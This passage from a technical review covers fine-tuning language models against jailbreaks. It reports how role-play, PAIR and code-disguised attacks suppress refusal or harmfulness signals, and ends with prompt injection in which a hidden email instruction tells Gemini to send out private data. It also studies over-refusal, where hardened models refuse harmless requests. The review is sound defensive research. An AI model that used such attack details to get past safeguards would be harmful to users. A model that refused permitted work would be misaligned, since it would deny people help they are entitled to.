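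With more unsafe pairs, resistance to the jailbreak rose sharply, but average accuracy on the two sets of questions fell from 47% to 35%. The drop on XNLI is particularly suspicious because the model trained only on unsafe pairs scored 23%, while guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. The model may have been refusing questions or answering in the wrong form, which would look like resistance in the jailbreak test. The researchers suggest that the model's refusals were too brief and that fuller explanations might preserve more of its usefulness.

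### What the model learns from attacks

One explanation for these results is that fine-tuning teaches a model to recognise attacks by surface features, such as certain role-play openings, persuasive phrases or unusual formats, so it does not refuse when an attacker writes differently. Another is that the model learns to recognise harmful aims, but only weakly, so a strong jailbreak still overrides its tendency to refuse.

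The results for the reframed question support the surface explanation. The question asked for dangerous material fairly openly, yet it worked on models that had just learned to refuse thousands of elaborate attacks. The Self-Defence results are evidence against that explanation, because adding more unsafe requests, most of them plain, eventually helped against a role-play jailbreak. But a larger share of unsafe requests also left fewer helpful examples in the file, so the model may have become reluctant to answer anything. The researchers could have checked this by putting harmless questions inside the same jailbreak.

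Research on open-weight models suggests that a single explanation will not fit every attack. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for signs of harmfulness and refusal in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for 300 harmful prompts and for 300 harmless ones, then took the difference:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\left\|\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}\right\|}$$

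The result, v, is a direction in activation space. Measured at the end of the user's request, v indicates whether the model represents the request as harmful, and just afterwards, as the model is about to reply, it indicates whether the model will refuse. The researchers then checked how successful jailbreaks changed these two signals.

A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR's rewrites suppressed the harmfulness signal, even though the refusal signal was active. An attack that disguised requests as computer code suppressed both. With the role-play and PAIR attacks, the harmfulness signal came back strongly after the model had started writing its answer, which was too late to stop the answer.

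If GPT-3.5 Turbo works similarly, training on role-play attacks should also help against other attacks that suppress refusal, but not against requests whose harm the model fails to detect. The reframed question may be such a request, since it also succeeded against every untrained model and several of the filters.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) gives another reason to expect uneven transfer. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used ten kinds of attack, leaving one out of training at a time. On the omitted attack, the probes' average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than random guessing. One model without safety training was an exception. If different attacks rely on different features of a prompt, fine-tuning against one could leave a model almost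 as vulnerable to others.

There is also evidence that a defence can transfer well. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that selects and rescales attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its harmful training examples were all plain requests, and 96.6% when they also included human-written jailbreaks and optimised strings. The model could apparently resist disguised requests without being trained on them.

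A customer who can only upload a training file cannot adjust attention heads, and ordinary fine-tuning may not generalise as well. For example, the Llama 2 model trained on WildJailbreak without the disguised attacks stayed vulnerable to them. The hosted results best fit the explanation that models learn the surface features of attacks, although models also learn something about harmful aims, since they refuse new requests in familiar disguises.

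A company could investigate this with two small tests on its own model. The first puts harmless questions into a jailbreak format from the training set. If the model refuses them, it has probably learned to refuse the format. The second makes the same harmful request plainly and in a new jailbreak format. If the model refuses only the plain version, it recognises the harmful aim but has not learned to keep refusing when the format changes.

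### Many wordings of one disguise

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) measured transfer more carefully in a hosted experiment on a related problem. They studied prompts that nudge a model towards a wrong answer, not jailbreaks, but they also wanted the model to give the same response however the question was presented.

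Researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and saved its reasoning. They then added a hint that the user favoured a particular answer, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model to reason as it had without the hint. The training file had 10,000 of these examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. A control model was trained on the same kinds of questions without the hints. They averaged the results over eight training runs for each version, which makes them less subject to chance than a single run.

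On new tasks, the hint's effect on the model's answers fell from 23% to 3%. For eight other misleading cues, which the training did not include, the average effect fell from 43% to 27%. The control model's average was 38%, so some of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Transfer varied greatly from cue to cue. The effect of a wrongly answered example fell from 36% to 10%, but the effect of changing the order of two options fell only from 51% to 49%. The researchers saw no obvious pattern that would have let them predict these differences.

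Training with 64 paraphrases of the hint reduced the effect of the unfamiliar cues by 37% on average, compared with 20% with only one version. A company hardening a model against role-play attacks should therefore probably word each disguise in many ways, even if it cannot think of new kinds of attack. It would still need to test other kinds separately, since training can have almost no effect on one cue even when the average improves.

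### Newer models

There seems to be no published experiment in which a customer hardened GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through a hosted service and then tested it on unfamiliar jailbreaks. It is less clear whether anyone has tried this with hosted versions of Gemini, Claude or Amazon's Nova. The closest evidence for a newer closed model comes from Google DeepMind, which trained its own model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

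*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* describes a method that a customer could largely reproduce with a training file. The researchers wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in several kinds of jailbreak. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then trained each model to respond to the wrapped request with its own refusal of the plain one.

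On two sets of jailbreak tests, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9% and from 47.2% to 8.4%. Both sets mixed jailbreaks from training with new ones, and the results don't separate them, so the model could have done much worse on the new ones than these averages suggest. It also answered only 73.1% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, down from 98.1%. The training data included no such requests, and the researchers expected that adding some would help.

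Tests of recent open-weight models show that a model can behave well on plain requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated harmful requests into dozens of languages and added local details, such as the names of organisations. Apertus-v1.5-8B gave harmful answers to 1.8% of these requests when they were plain and to 24.6% in a test with jailbreaks, a gap much like the one Deng and colleagues found in ChatGPT. Qwen3.5-27B complied with less than 0.1% of the jailbreak prompts, so a developer's own training can produce much stronger resistance. But Qwen also refused 31.1% of the harmless requests presented in the same way. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked.

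## Over-refusal and lost ability

A hardened model can become less useful in three ways. It may refuse ordinary requests, such as a question about adding fractions. It may refuse harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a role play about a medieval siege. Or it may still answer but do worse at tasks unrelated to safety. These losses need separate tests because training can cause one without the others.

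### Tests for each loss

A company's own logs are the best source of ordinary requests for testing, since no public collection matches its users. Models rarely refuse such requests, so the sample has to be large. Suppose the original model refuses 1% of them and the hardened model refuses 2%. The company would have to send about 2,300 requests to each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

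Researchers test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse. *XSTest* has 250 of them, all one-sentence questions in English. They fall into ten types, including questions that use words with two meanings, questions about violence in video games and questions about historical events. Another 200 prompts change the safe ones as little as possible to make them unsafe, which exposes models that answer everything. *XSTest* sorted the replies by hand and counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so a model can get a perfect score with useless answers.

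In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) considered XSTest too easy for newer models because Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of its questions properly. They had Mixtral, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories and turn each into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten requests were harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, plus 600 harmful prompts.

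Some of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts are harmful. When Cui and colleagues compared the vote with experts' labels, they found that it had passed 16% of the harmful prompts. They estimate that this leaves less than 2% of the benchmark mislabelled. The proportion is probably higher in the hard subset, since models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful, so a company should not aim for a refusal rate of zero on that subset. Cui and colleagues also told Mixtral to avoid fictional settings, so a model that had learned to refuse all role play could still do well on OR-Bench. To detect this, a company needs harmless prompts in a jailbreak format, such as the disguised harmless ones in WildJailbreak.

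Common tests of performance on unrelated tasks are GSM8K (school maths problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). A score can fall because the model answers wrongly or because it refuses, as may have happened in the Self-Defence experiment, so a company should count refusals separately. Some multiple-choice tests can miss refusals because researchers often score them by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers. A model that would refuse a question in conversation can still get it right on such a test. Public tests also leave out the product's own tasks, so they may not show that a tutoring model has become worse at explaining maths problems it can still solve.

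Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found that those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). But these models differ in much more than their safety training. Measuring how much over-refusal or lost ability a particular training file causes requires changing only that file.

### Training a model on its own failures

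Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their results are indirect evidence about hosted services, but both models had already received refusal training, as hosted chat models do.

They began with 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Each model answered every request 64 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The difficulty of a prompt p was its harmful rate:

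$$h(p) = \frac{\text{number of harmful answers to } p}{64}$$

The researchers discarded prompts with a rate of 0, because the model had nothing to correct, and prompts with a rate of 1, because it had given no safe answer to copy. This left about half the prompts, 2,388 for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. For each one, they randomly picked one of the model's own harmless answers as the answer to learn. They then trained each model on the harder half of its list, which were the prompts that the 8B model had answered harmfully at least six times in 64, and the 3B model at least eight times.

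A customer of a hosted service could copy this method, since it needs only the model's replies, but would have to generate and judge 320,000 of them. Sixteen replies per prompt would reduce that total to a quarter and still catch 81% of prompts that succeed one time in ten, although the ranking would be rougher. The provider may also object to the traffic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that, during tests of a hosted model on 440 unsafe requests, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. They finished the tests without the ten questions that had probably caused the warning.

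Gupta and colleagues compared training on the hardest attacks with training on a random half of the same list. They trained a control copy on an equal number of ordinary requests, paired with the model's own answers. They trained two more copies on attacks alternating one for one with harmless prompts in a jailbreak format, which were paired with helpful answers. Since this doubled the amount of training, they also ran a longer control. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the 8B model first, then the 3B model. WildGuardMix is a separate collection of prompts.

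| Training data | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused (WildJailbreak) | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused (WildGuardMix) | Plain harmless prompts refused (WildGuardMix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5%, 20.1% | 22.4%, 14.3% | 20.2%, 21.8% | 4.5%, 5.1% |
| Ordinary requests | 12.8%, 11.8% | 32.4%, 17.6% | 28.4%, 28.1% | 4.7%, 4.1% |
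| Hardest attacks | 2.1%, 1.1% | 83.8%, 90.0% | 80.4%, 94.1% | 32.0%, 55.1% |
| Random attacks | 3.1%, 0.9% | 78.6%, 91.4% | 74.3%, 92.3% | 35.7%, 43.5% |
| Ordinary requests, longer run | 13.6%, 15.7% | 30.5%, 15.2% | 24.2%, 26.8% | 5.5%, 3.9% |
| Hardest attacks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1%, 3.4% | 49.0%, 66.2% | 51.2%, 72.5% | 14.3%, 19.0% |
| Random attacks and harmless lookalikes | 7.9%, 6.8% | 30.0%, 52.4% | 39.8%, 54.5% | 16.7%, 13.7% |

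Training on attacks alone cut the attack success rate to 1–3%, but the models then refused 74–94% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, up from 14–22%. They also refused a third to a half of ordinary harmless requests. A tutor that refused this often would be nearly useless for role play and of little use for other tasks.

Training on ordinary requests, the control, raised refusals of jailbreak-style prompts by 3 to 10 points, while training on attacks raised them by 54 to 77 points. The attacks, rather than fine-tuning itself, therefore caused nearly all of the over-refusal.

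The control also makes the safety gain look smaller for the 3B model. Its ASR fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on ordinary requests alone, so more than two-fifths of the fall to 1.1% may not have come from training on the attacks. But the longer control run ended at 15.7%, and with a single random seed it is hard to know how much of this is chance.

Adding the harmless lookalikes reduced refusals of jailbreak-style prompts to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B model, but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 points. This was a good trade, but the end result was still poor because the models refused about three to four times as many plain harmless requests as before training.

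The lookalikes, which all came from WildJailbreak, may also have helped most with prompts similar to them. After training on random attacks and lookalikes, the 8B model refused 30.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, about the same as the longer control run (30.5%). On WildGuardMix's jailbreak-style prompts, it refused 39.8% and the control 24.2%. A company that tested only on WildJailbreak would have concluded that training on the attacks had not increased over-refusal.

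Choosing the hardest attacks made less difference than adding lookalikes. When the file included lookalikes, using the hardest attacks instead of random ones gave an ASR about 3 points lower, but a refusal rate on jailbreak-style prompts 11 to 19 points higher. A company mainly worried about over-refusal might do better with the random half. The study did not test general ability, so it cannot show whether the models also became worse at the questions they did answer.

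### Studies that found smaller costs

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open-weight base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models' replies to harmful requests much less harmful.

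Training LLaMA 7B with 2,000 safety examples hardly changed its general ability. It scored 77.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, compared with 77.2% without those examples. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, it scored 79.3% instead of 79.7%. But it gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 XSTest questions, a problem that BoolQ and PIQA don't detect.

Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks and expected expert attackers to find ways through. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn to refuse plain harmful requests, an easier task than resisting disguised ones, without losing general ability.

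Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives more recent figures, from December, for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Scale AI sells this kind of work. It also built the training prompts and the benchmark, FORTRESS, that it used to measure the result. FORTRESS contains 500 dangerous prompts, which produce a risk score, and 500 harmless lookalikes. (The risk score is not an ASR, so it cannot go beside the Llama figures.)

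With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, training lowered the risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 and raised the over-refusal score from 8.0% to 12.5%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond did not fall. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, is the one a hosted customer could most easily copy. It alone lowered the risk score to 20.8, about half of the total improvement, without adding refusals. The later stages, which included preference tuning, produced the rest of the improvement and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

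Reasoning mattered more than training. The risk score fell from 56.4 to 38.1 when reasoning was switched off, so the hardened model without reasoning was still worse than the original model with it. A company whose model has a reasoning mode should probably test that mode before paying for training.

Scale AI also used reinforcement learning, at a cost of about $186, to train another Nemotron model, Bolt, to decline requests to profile people, such as guessing which job applicants were born abroad. After training, the model declined 59% of such requests on the first try, up from 8%, and it completed 99.8% of matching lawful tasks both before and after training. These requests were not jailbreaks, but the result shows that a model can refuse far more of one kind of request and still help with matching harmless ones. Bolt did refuse slightly more on one general over-refusal benchmark.

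### Why the costs differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different losses. Bianchi and colleagues reported little loss because benchmark scores held steady, but their most heavily trained model also did badly on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The share of harmful examples matters too. It was at most 9% in their training files, and 50% or 100% in the Llama runs of Gupta and colleagues. In the past-tense experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, over-refusal also rose with the share of adversarial examples.

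The content of the harmful examples may matter as much as their number. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that most of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes a polite plea for help and the idea of making a video. Training links all of this to refusal, so the model may also refuse other requests that share the harmless parts.

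To test for over-refusal, researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. Before training, a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary instructions, it refused 71%, and 45% when the researchers reworded the cleaned-up requests to be much less like the originals.

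This would explain why training on jailbreak prompts causes so much over-refusal, since a long role play contains a few harmful words and hundreds of harmless ones. It would also explain why the lookalikes helped.

Xue and colleagues then used 248 cleaned-up requests with helpful answers as the harmless part of the training set, and compared them with about 22,000 instructions from the public Alpaca collection. The table gives refusal rates for the Llama model.

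| Test | Before training | With 22,000 Alpaca instructions | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (ordinary dialogue) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| OR-Bench hard subset | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |

The matched requests did better on every test, but left the model somewhat less safe. On one set of harmful requests, the ASR was 8% with matched requests and 1.4% with Alpaca. It is unclear why the Alpaca model did so badly, since Bianchi and colleagues' models still answered general instructions after training on about as much Alpaca data. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which may have inflated the figures. Even so, a small set of well-chosen lookalikes seems to help more than a large number of unrelated conversations.

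The training method can also change which harmless prompts a model refuses. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the Alpaca instructions, the Llama model refused no maths problems and only 7% of the Koala prompts, but still refused 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. A customer who trained GPT-5 through Microsoft this way could see normal results on everyday requests and not notice that the model was refusing harmless requests on sensitive topics.

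### Honest users turned away for each attack

A refusal rate means little until a company knows how many of its requests are attacks. Let q be the share of requests that are attacks and Δr the rise in the refusal rate among honest requests. If each request comes from a different person, then

$$\text{honest users turned away per attack faced} = \frac{(1-q)\,\Delta r}{q}$$

If one request in 1,000 is an attack and over-refusal rises by 5 percentage points, the model refuses about 50 more harmless requests for every attack it receives (0.999 × 0.05 / 0.001). With the same rise, the number is about 18 if one request in 365 is an attack, the rate in the WildChat logs, and slightly less than one if one request in 20 is an attack.

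Most of those attacks would have failed anyway. If hardening lowers the ASR from 20% to 2%, it stops 18 attacks in every 100, so the company turns away about 280 honest users for each attack it stops. The number is higher if attackers who fail keep trying until they succeed.

The rise in refusals has to come from the company's real traffic, not from XSTest or OR-Bench. If 2% of honest requests resemble attacks and the model refuses half of these that it used to answer, the overall rise is only 1 point, or about ten honest users per attack faced. A small rise on plain requests can cost more. The 8B Llama model trained on the hardest attacks and lookalikes refused about 10 points more plain harmless prompts than the original did. If the same happened with real users, the company would turn away about 1,500 of them for each attack it stopped. (The rise would probably be smaller in practice,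 because the original model refused 4.5% of those prompts, which suggests that many were on sensitive subjects.)

At a rate of 280 needless refusals per prevented attack, hardening is worthwhile if one successful attack would do more harm than those refusals combined. Detailed help with a lethal weapon would easily meet that standard, but a rude poem would not. A refusal does little harm when the user can rephrase the question or reach a member of staff, but it can be harmful when, for example, a pupil asks an AI tutor about a friend's self-harm and gets a stock apology. A company could therefore accept a high refusal rate for a few dangerous subjects and require a much lower one elsewhere, but it would need to measure the two separately.

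### Ordinary training data can loosen refusals

Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations that make up most of a hardening file can also weaken a model's existing refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on two sets of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, made it more likely to answer harmful requests. After one epoch on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Adding 250 harmful requests with refusals to the Alpaca file reduced the rate to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, so the extra refusals did not lower the rate further.

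OpenAI may have reduced the problem since then. In 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* used the service to train GPT-4o mini on the same two collections. On average, the trained copies gave harmful answers less often than the original, while two open-weight models became more harmful. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have added safeguards, either during training or afterwards. Results still varied widely between random seeds, and a few of the trained copies' answers were more abusive than any from the original.

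Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals in newer open-weight models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. In the main experiment, which used LoRA on seven of the chat models, training on Alpaca had this effect in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the maths problems weakened them in one model by 23 to 35 points.

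Fine-tuning a model to tutor maths may make it less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two models after training on GSM8K. Cao and colleagues, however, found that one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept its refusals after the same kind of maths training. Differences in the training settings may explain the conflict.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the trained copies. At the end of the user's request, it separated the two as well as before in every copy. At the last position before the reply, copies with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, and the others kept 87%. The models apparently still detected harmful requests but had a weaker tendency to refuse them. Including a modest number of refusals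 in the training file might restore that tendency. However, Cao and colleagues did not test a repair, and the repair was only partial in a separate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

One precaution is to train on the model's own answers to ordinary questions. In the 2025 experiments, this weakened the refusals of Llama-3.2-1B much less than training on the answers supplied with Alpaca and Dolly. Gupta and colleagues also trained the control copies of their larger Llama models this way, but it did not fully protect them. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, the 8B model's ASR rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, and to 8.1% in the longer run. The 3B model's ASR rose from 8.0% to 10.6%, and to 16.6% in the longer run. ASR was below 2% in every copy trained on attacks.

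A company can detect the effect by training a control model on data in which additional ordinary conversations replace the attacks. It should test the original, control and hardened models on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. If the control complies with more plain harmful requests than the original, the ordinary conversations are weakening its refusals, and the company should try different answers in those conversations or a lower learning rate before adding more attacks.

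One control run may not be enough. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, across model copies that differed only in the random seed. A gap of a few points between two single runs may therefore be due to chance.

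## Repeating attack and training in rounds

After hardening a model once, a company can attack it again, pair the attacks that still work with correct answers, add them to the training file, and retrain. Each round adds attacks that beat the latest version of the model, which restores part of the search for attacks that is lost when training on a fixed file.

No customer seems to have published a test of this loop on a hosted model, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from open-weight models and from AI companies training their own models.

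### The loop

1. Measure the original model's ASR, over-refusal and general ability on prompts kept out of training. Set a target for ASR and limits for the other two.
2. Attack the current model, allowing a fixed number of attempts per request.
3. Judge the replies, and check by hand the ones marked as harmful.
4. Write a correct answer to each successful attack, and a matching harmless lookalike with a helpful answer.
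5. Add both to the earlier examples and train a new copy.
6. Attack the new copy from scratch with the same number of attempts, and repeat the over-refusal and ability tests.
7. Stop when fresh attacks succeed less often than the target. If over-refusal passes its limit, go back to the previous copy and change the mix of examples. Otherwise, return to step 2.

A customer can run all seven steps on a file-upload service, because the attacks and tests need only the model's replies and step 5 is an ordinary training job. But the attacks stay fixed while a job runs, so refreshing them between weight updates requires control of the training loop, through a service such as Tinker or on a rented machine.

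In step 5, the company can start again from the original model or continue from the latest copy. Starting again means paying to train on the whole file each round. At Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash, five rounds with a file of 10,000 records would cost at least $900. Training the latest copy on only the new attacks is cheaper, but the model may forget what it learned from the old ones.

To apply the stopping rule with 95% confidence that attacks succeed on fewer than 2% of requests, a company would need to test about 150 fresh harmful requests without a single successful attack. Successful attacks may also become rare because the attacker has run out of ideas, so it makes sense to bring in a different attacker before stopping.

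Automated attackers can make step 2 much faster. Anthropic's Anvil uses Claude to search for ways past the company's safeguards, including its filters. It found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity test combinations and equalled them in the other, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026). In one bounty programme, people found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions in 430 hours.

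### Preference pairs from each round

Each round also produces data for preference tuning, because every successful attack yields a harmful reply that can serve as the rejected example. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* paired such replies with the model's own refusals of the same requests without the jailbreak. A company could do the reverse for over-refusal. If the tutor refuses a harmless question inside a role play but answers it when asked plainly, the answer becomes the preferred reply and the refusal becomes the rejected one.

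Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π₀ is the probability the model assigned to a reply before this training, and π_θ is the probability it assigns now. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is the beta setting that OpenAI's customers can adjust. The loss falls as the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than it did before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall even while y⁺ becomes less likely, as long as y⁻ becomes less likely faster.

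This may explain a result in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which compared supervised fine-tuning in Hausa with and without DPO afterward. Adding DPO reduced needless refusals to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt, but 94–95% of its refusals were of low quality. With supervised fine-tuning alone, 32% or 45% of replies to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality, depending on the training data. The paper concludes that supervised examples taught the model how to refuse fluently and DPO taught it when to refuse.

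Preference tuning can also increase over-refusal. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with several methods that adjust a model's activations as it runs. DPO gave the lowest ASR against two jailbreaks, but it raised over-refusal from the original model's 16.9% to 27.7%. Further training on harmless data reduced over-refusal to 17.5%, but the average ASR rose by 27 percentage points, so the model lost much of its resistance. A company that later fine-tunes its hardened model on, say, a new school subject should therefore include attacks in that training file too.

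Leaving out the pairs that correct needless refusals is risky. *QA-LIGN* (2025) describes a DPO model trained on 1,600 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and no general harmless prompts. The preferred replies came from a safety-trained Llama model and the rejected ones from an uncensored version. The paper warns that training such a model with a smaller batch size may make it safer but considerably less helpful on innocuous prompts.

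Training for more epochs on the same supervised file may not help either. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), raising the number of epochs from three to six did not improve the trade-off between safety and refusals. The learning rate affected that trade-off more.

Preference tuning requires customers to include the harmful replies in the training file, so a provider's data scan seems more likely to reject that file than a file of refusals.

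### A grader that scores both errors

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the company writes a grader instead of answers. Suppose the grader gives each reply one point unless it is harmful. Let p be the adversarial share of the training prompts and h the share of attacks that draw a harmful reply. The average score is

$$1-ph$$

Over-refusal does not appear in this formula, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Refusing everything is also easier to learn than telling attacks from harmless prompts that resemble them, so training is likely to produce such a model.

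A better grader also takes off c points when the model refuses a harmless prompt. If o is the share of harmless prompts refused, the average score becomes

$$1-ph-c(1-p)\,o$$

Even this can fail if harmless prompts are scarce. With c = 1, a model that gives harmful replies to 15% of attacks and refuses 2% of harmless prompts scores 0.863 when 90% of the prompts are attacks, while a model that refuses everything scores 0.9. When half are attacks, the first model scores 0.915 and the second scores 0.5. The grader should also check that answers to harmless prompts are useful, or the model could score well with vague replies that are not quite refusals.

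OpenAI's researchers dealt with this problem while training GPT-5 Mini to follow higher-ranking instructions when instructions conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks system messages first, then the developer's instructions, the user's messages and text returned by tools. In each training task, a higher-ranking message sets a rule, such as not revealing a PIN, and an attacker model writes a lower-ranking message to get the rule broken. The attacker could test drafts on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revise them, within a fixed number of tries. This happened at every training step, so the attacks became harder as the model improved, even though the attacker never changed.

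A model could have done well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever a password came up. The researchers therefore added harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that the instructions described as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. GPT-5 Mini's success rate on new tasks of this kind rose from 79% to 100%. Its score on a separate over-refusal test barely changed, from 91% to 90%, so the training improved how the model handled this kind of harmless request without making it more cautious about others.

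When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, it followed the rules 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. When its system message included a safety policy, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on science and maths tests stayed about the same. Chat quality slipped, and the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

A customer could not copy this directly to harden GPT-5 through Microsoft. Guo and colleagues scored every reply with a short Python program and left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because no such program can judge them. They considered models unreliable as judges in training, since the trained model may learn to give replies that score well without being good. For most jailbreaks, a customer would need to use a model as the judge and check the highest-scoring replies by hand.

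Some rules are easy for a program to check, though, and the fall in unsafe behaviour suggests that training on them may help more widely. In one of OpenAI's tests, which resembles the homework tutor, the standing instructions contain the answer to a maths problem and the user tries to extract it. GPT-5 Mini withheld the answer 96% of the time before training and 99% of the time afterwards.

### R2D2 and a single optimised attack

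Mazeika and colleagues developed R2D2, a method that updates a pool of attacks during training. They applied it to the base version of Mistral 7B for 500 steps, with five rounds of gradient search at each step, so each place in the pool came up about 22 times. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Each attack x aims to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening t. If r is a fixed refusal, the training loss is

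$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first term lowers the probability of the agreeable opening, the second raises the probability of the refusal, and L_ordinary is the loss on ordinary conversations.

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench's text requests for the resulting model and two others. Zephyr 7B is a chat model built from the same base without this training, and Llama 2 7B Chat had Meta's own safety training. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of revision at once.

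| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, as in R2D2's training | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 was the most resistant of the three models to the attack used in its training, but two other attacks, PAIR and TAP, still succeeded against it about half the time or more. Llama 2 resisted PAIR and TAP far better without such training. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several different attacks.

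R2D2's results on human-written jailbreaks are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. The model complied with 14.2% of plain requests, about the same rate as with these jailbreaks, so much of the improvement may come from learning to refuse at all. When a request included background material, such as a voter's profile, R2D2 complied 48% of the time without any jailbreak.

The method seems to have modestly reduced general ability. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and knowledge, while a comparable Mistral chat model scored 6.5.

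### Gemini and hidden instructions

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against several kinds of attack, though these were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which a user asks Gemini to deal with emails or other documents, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private information to the attacker.

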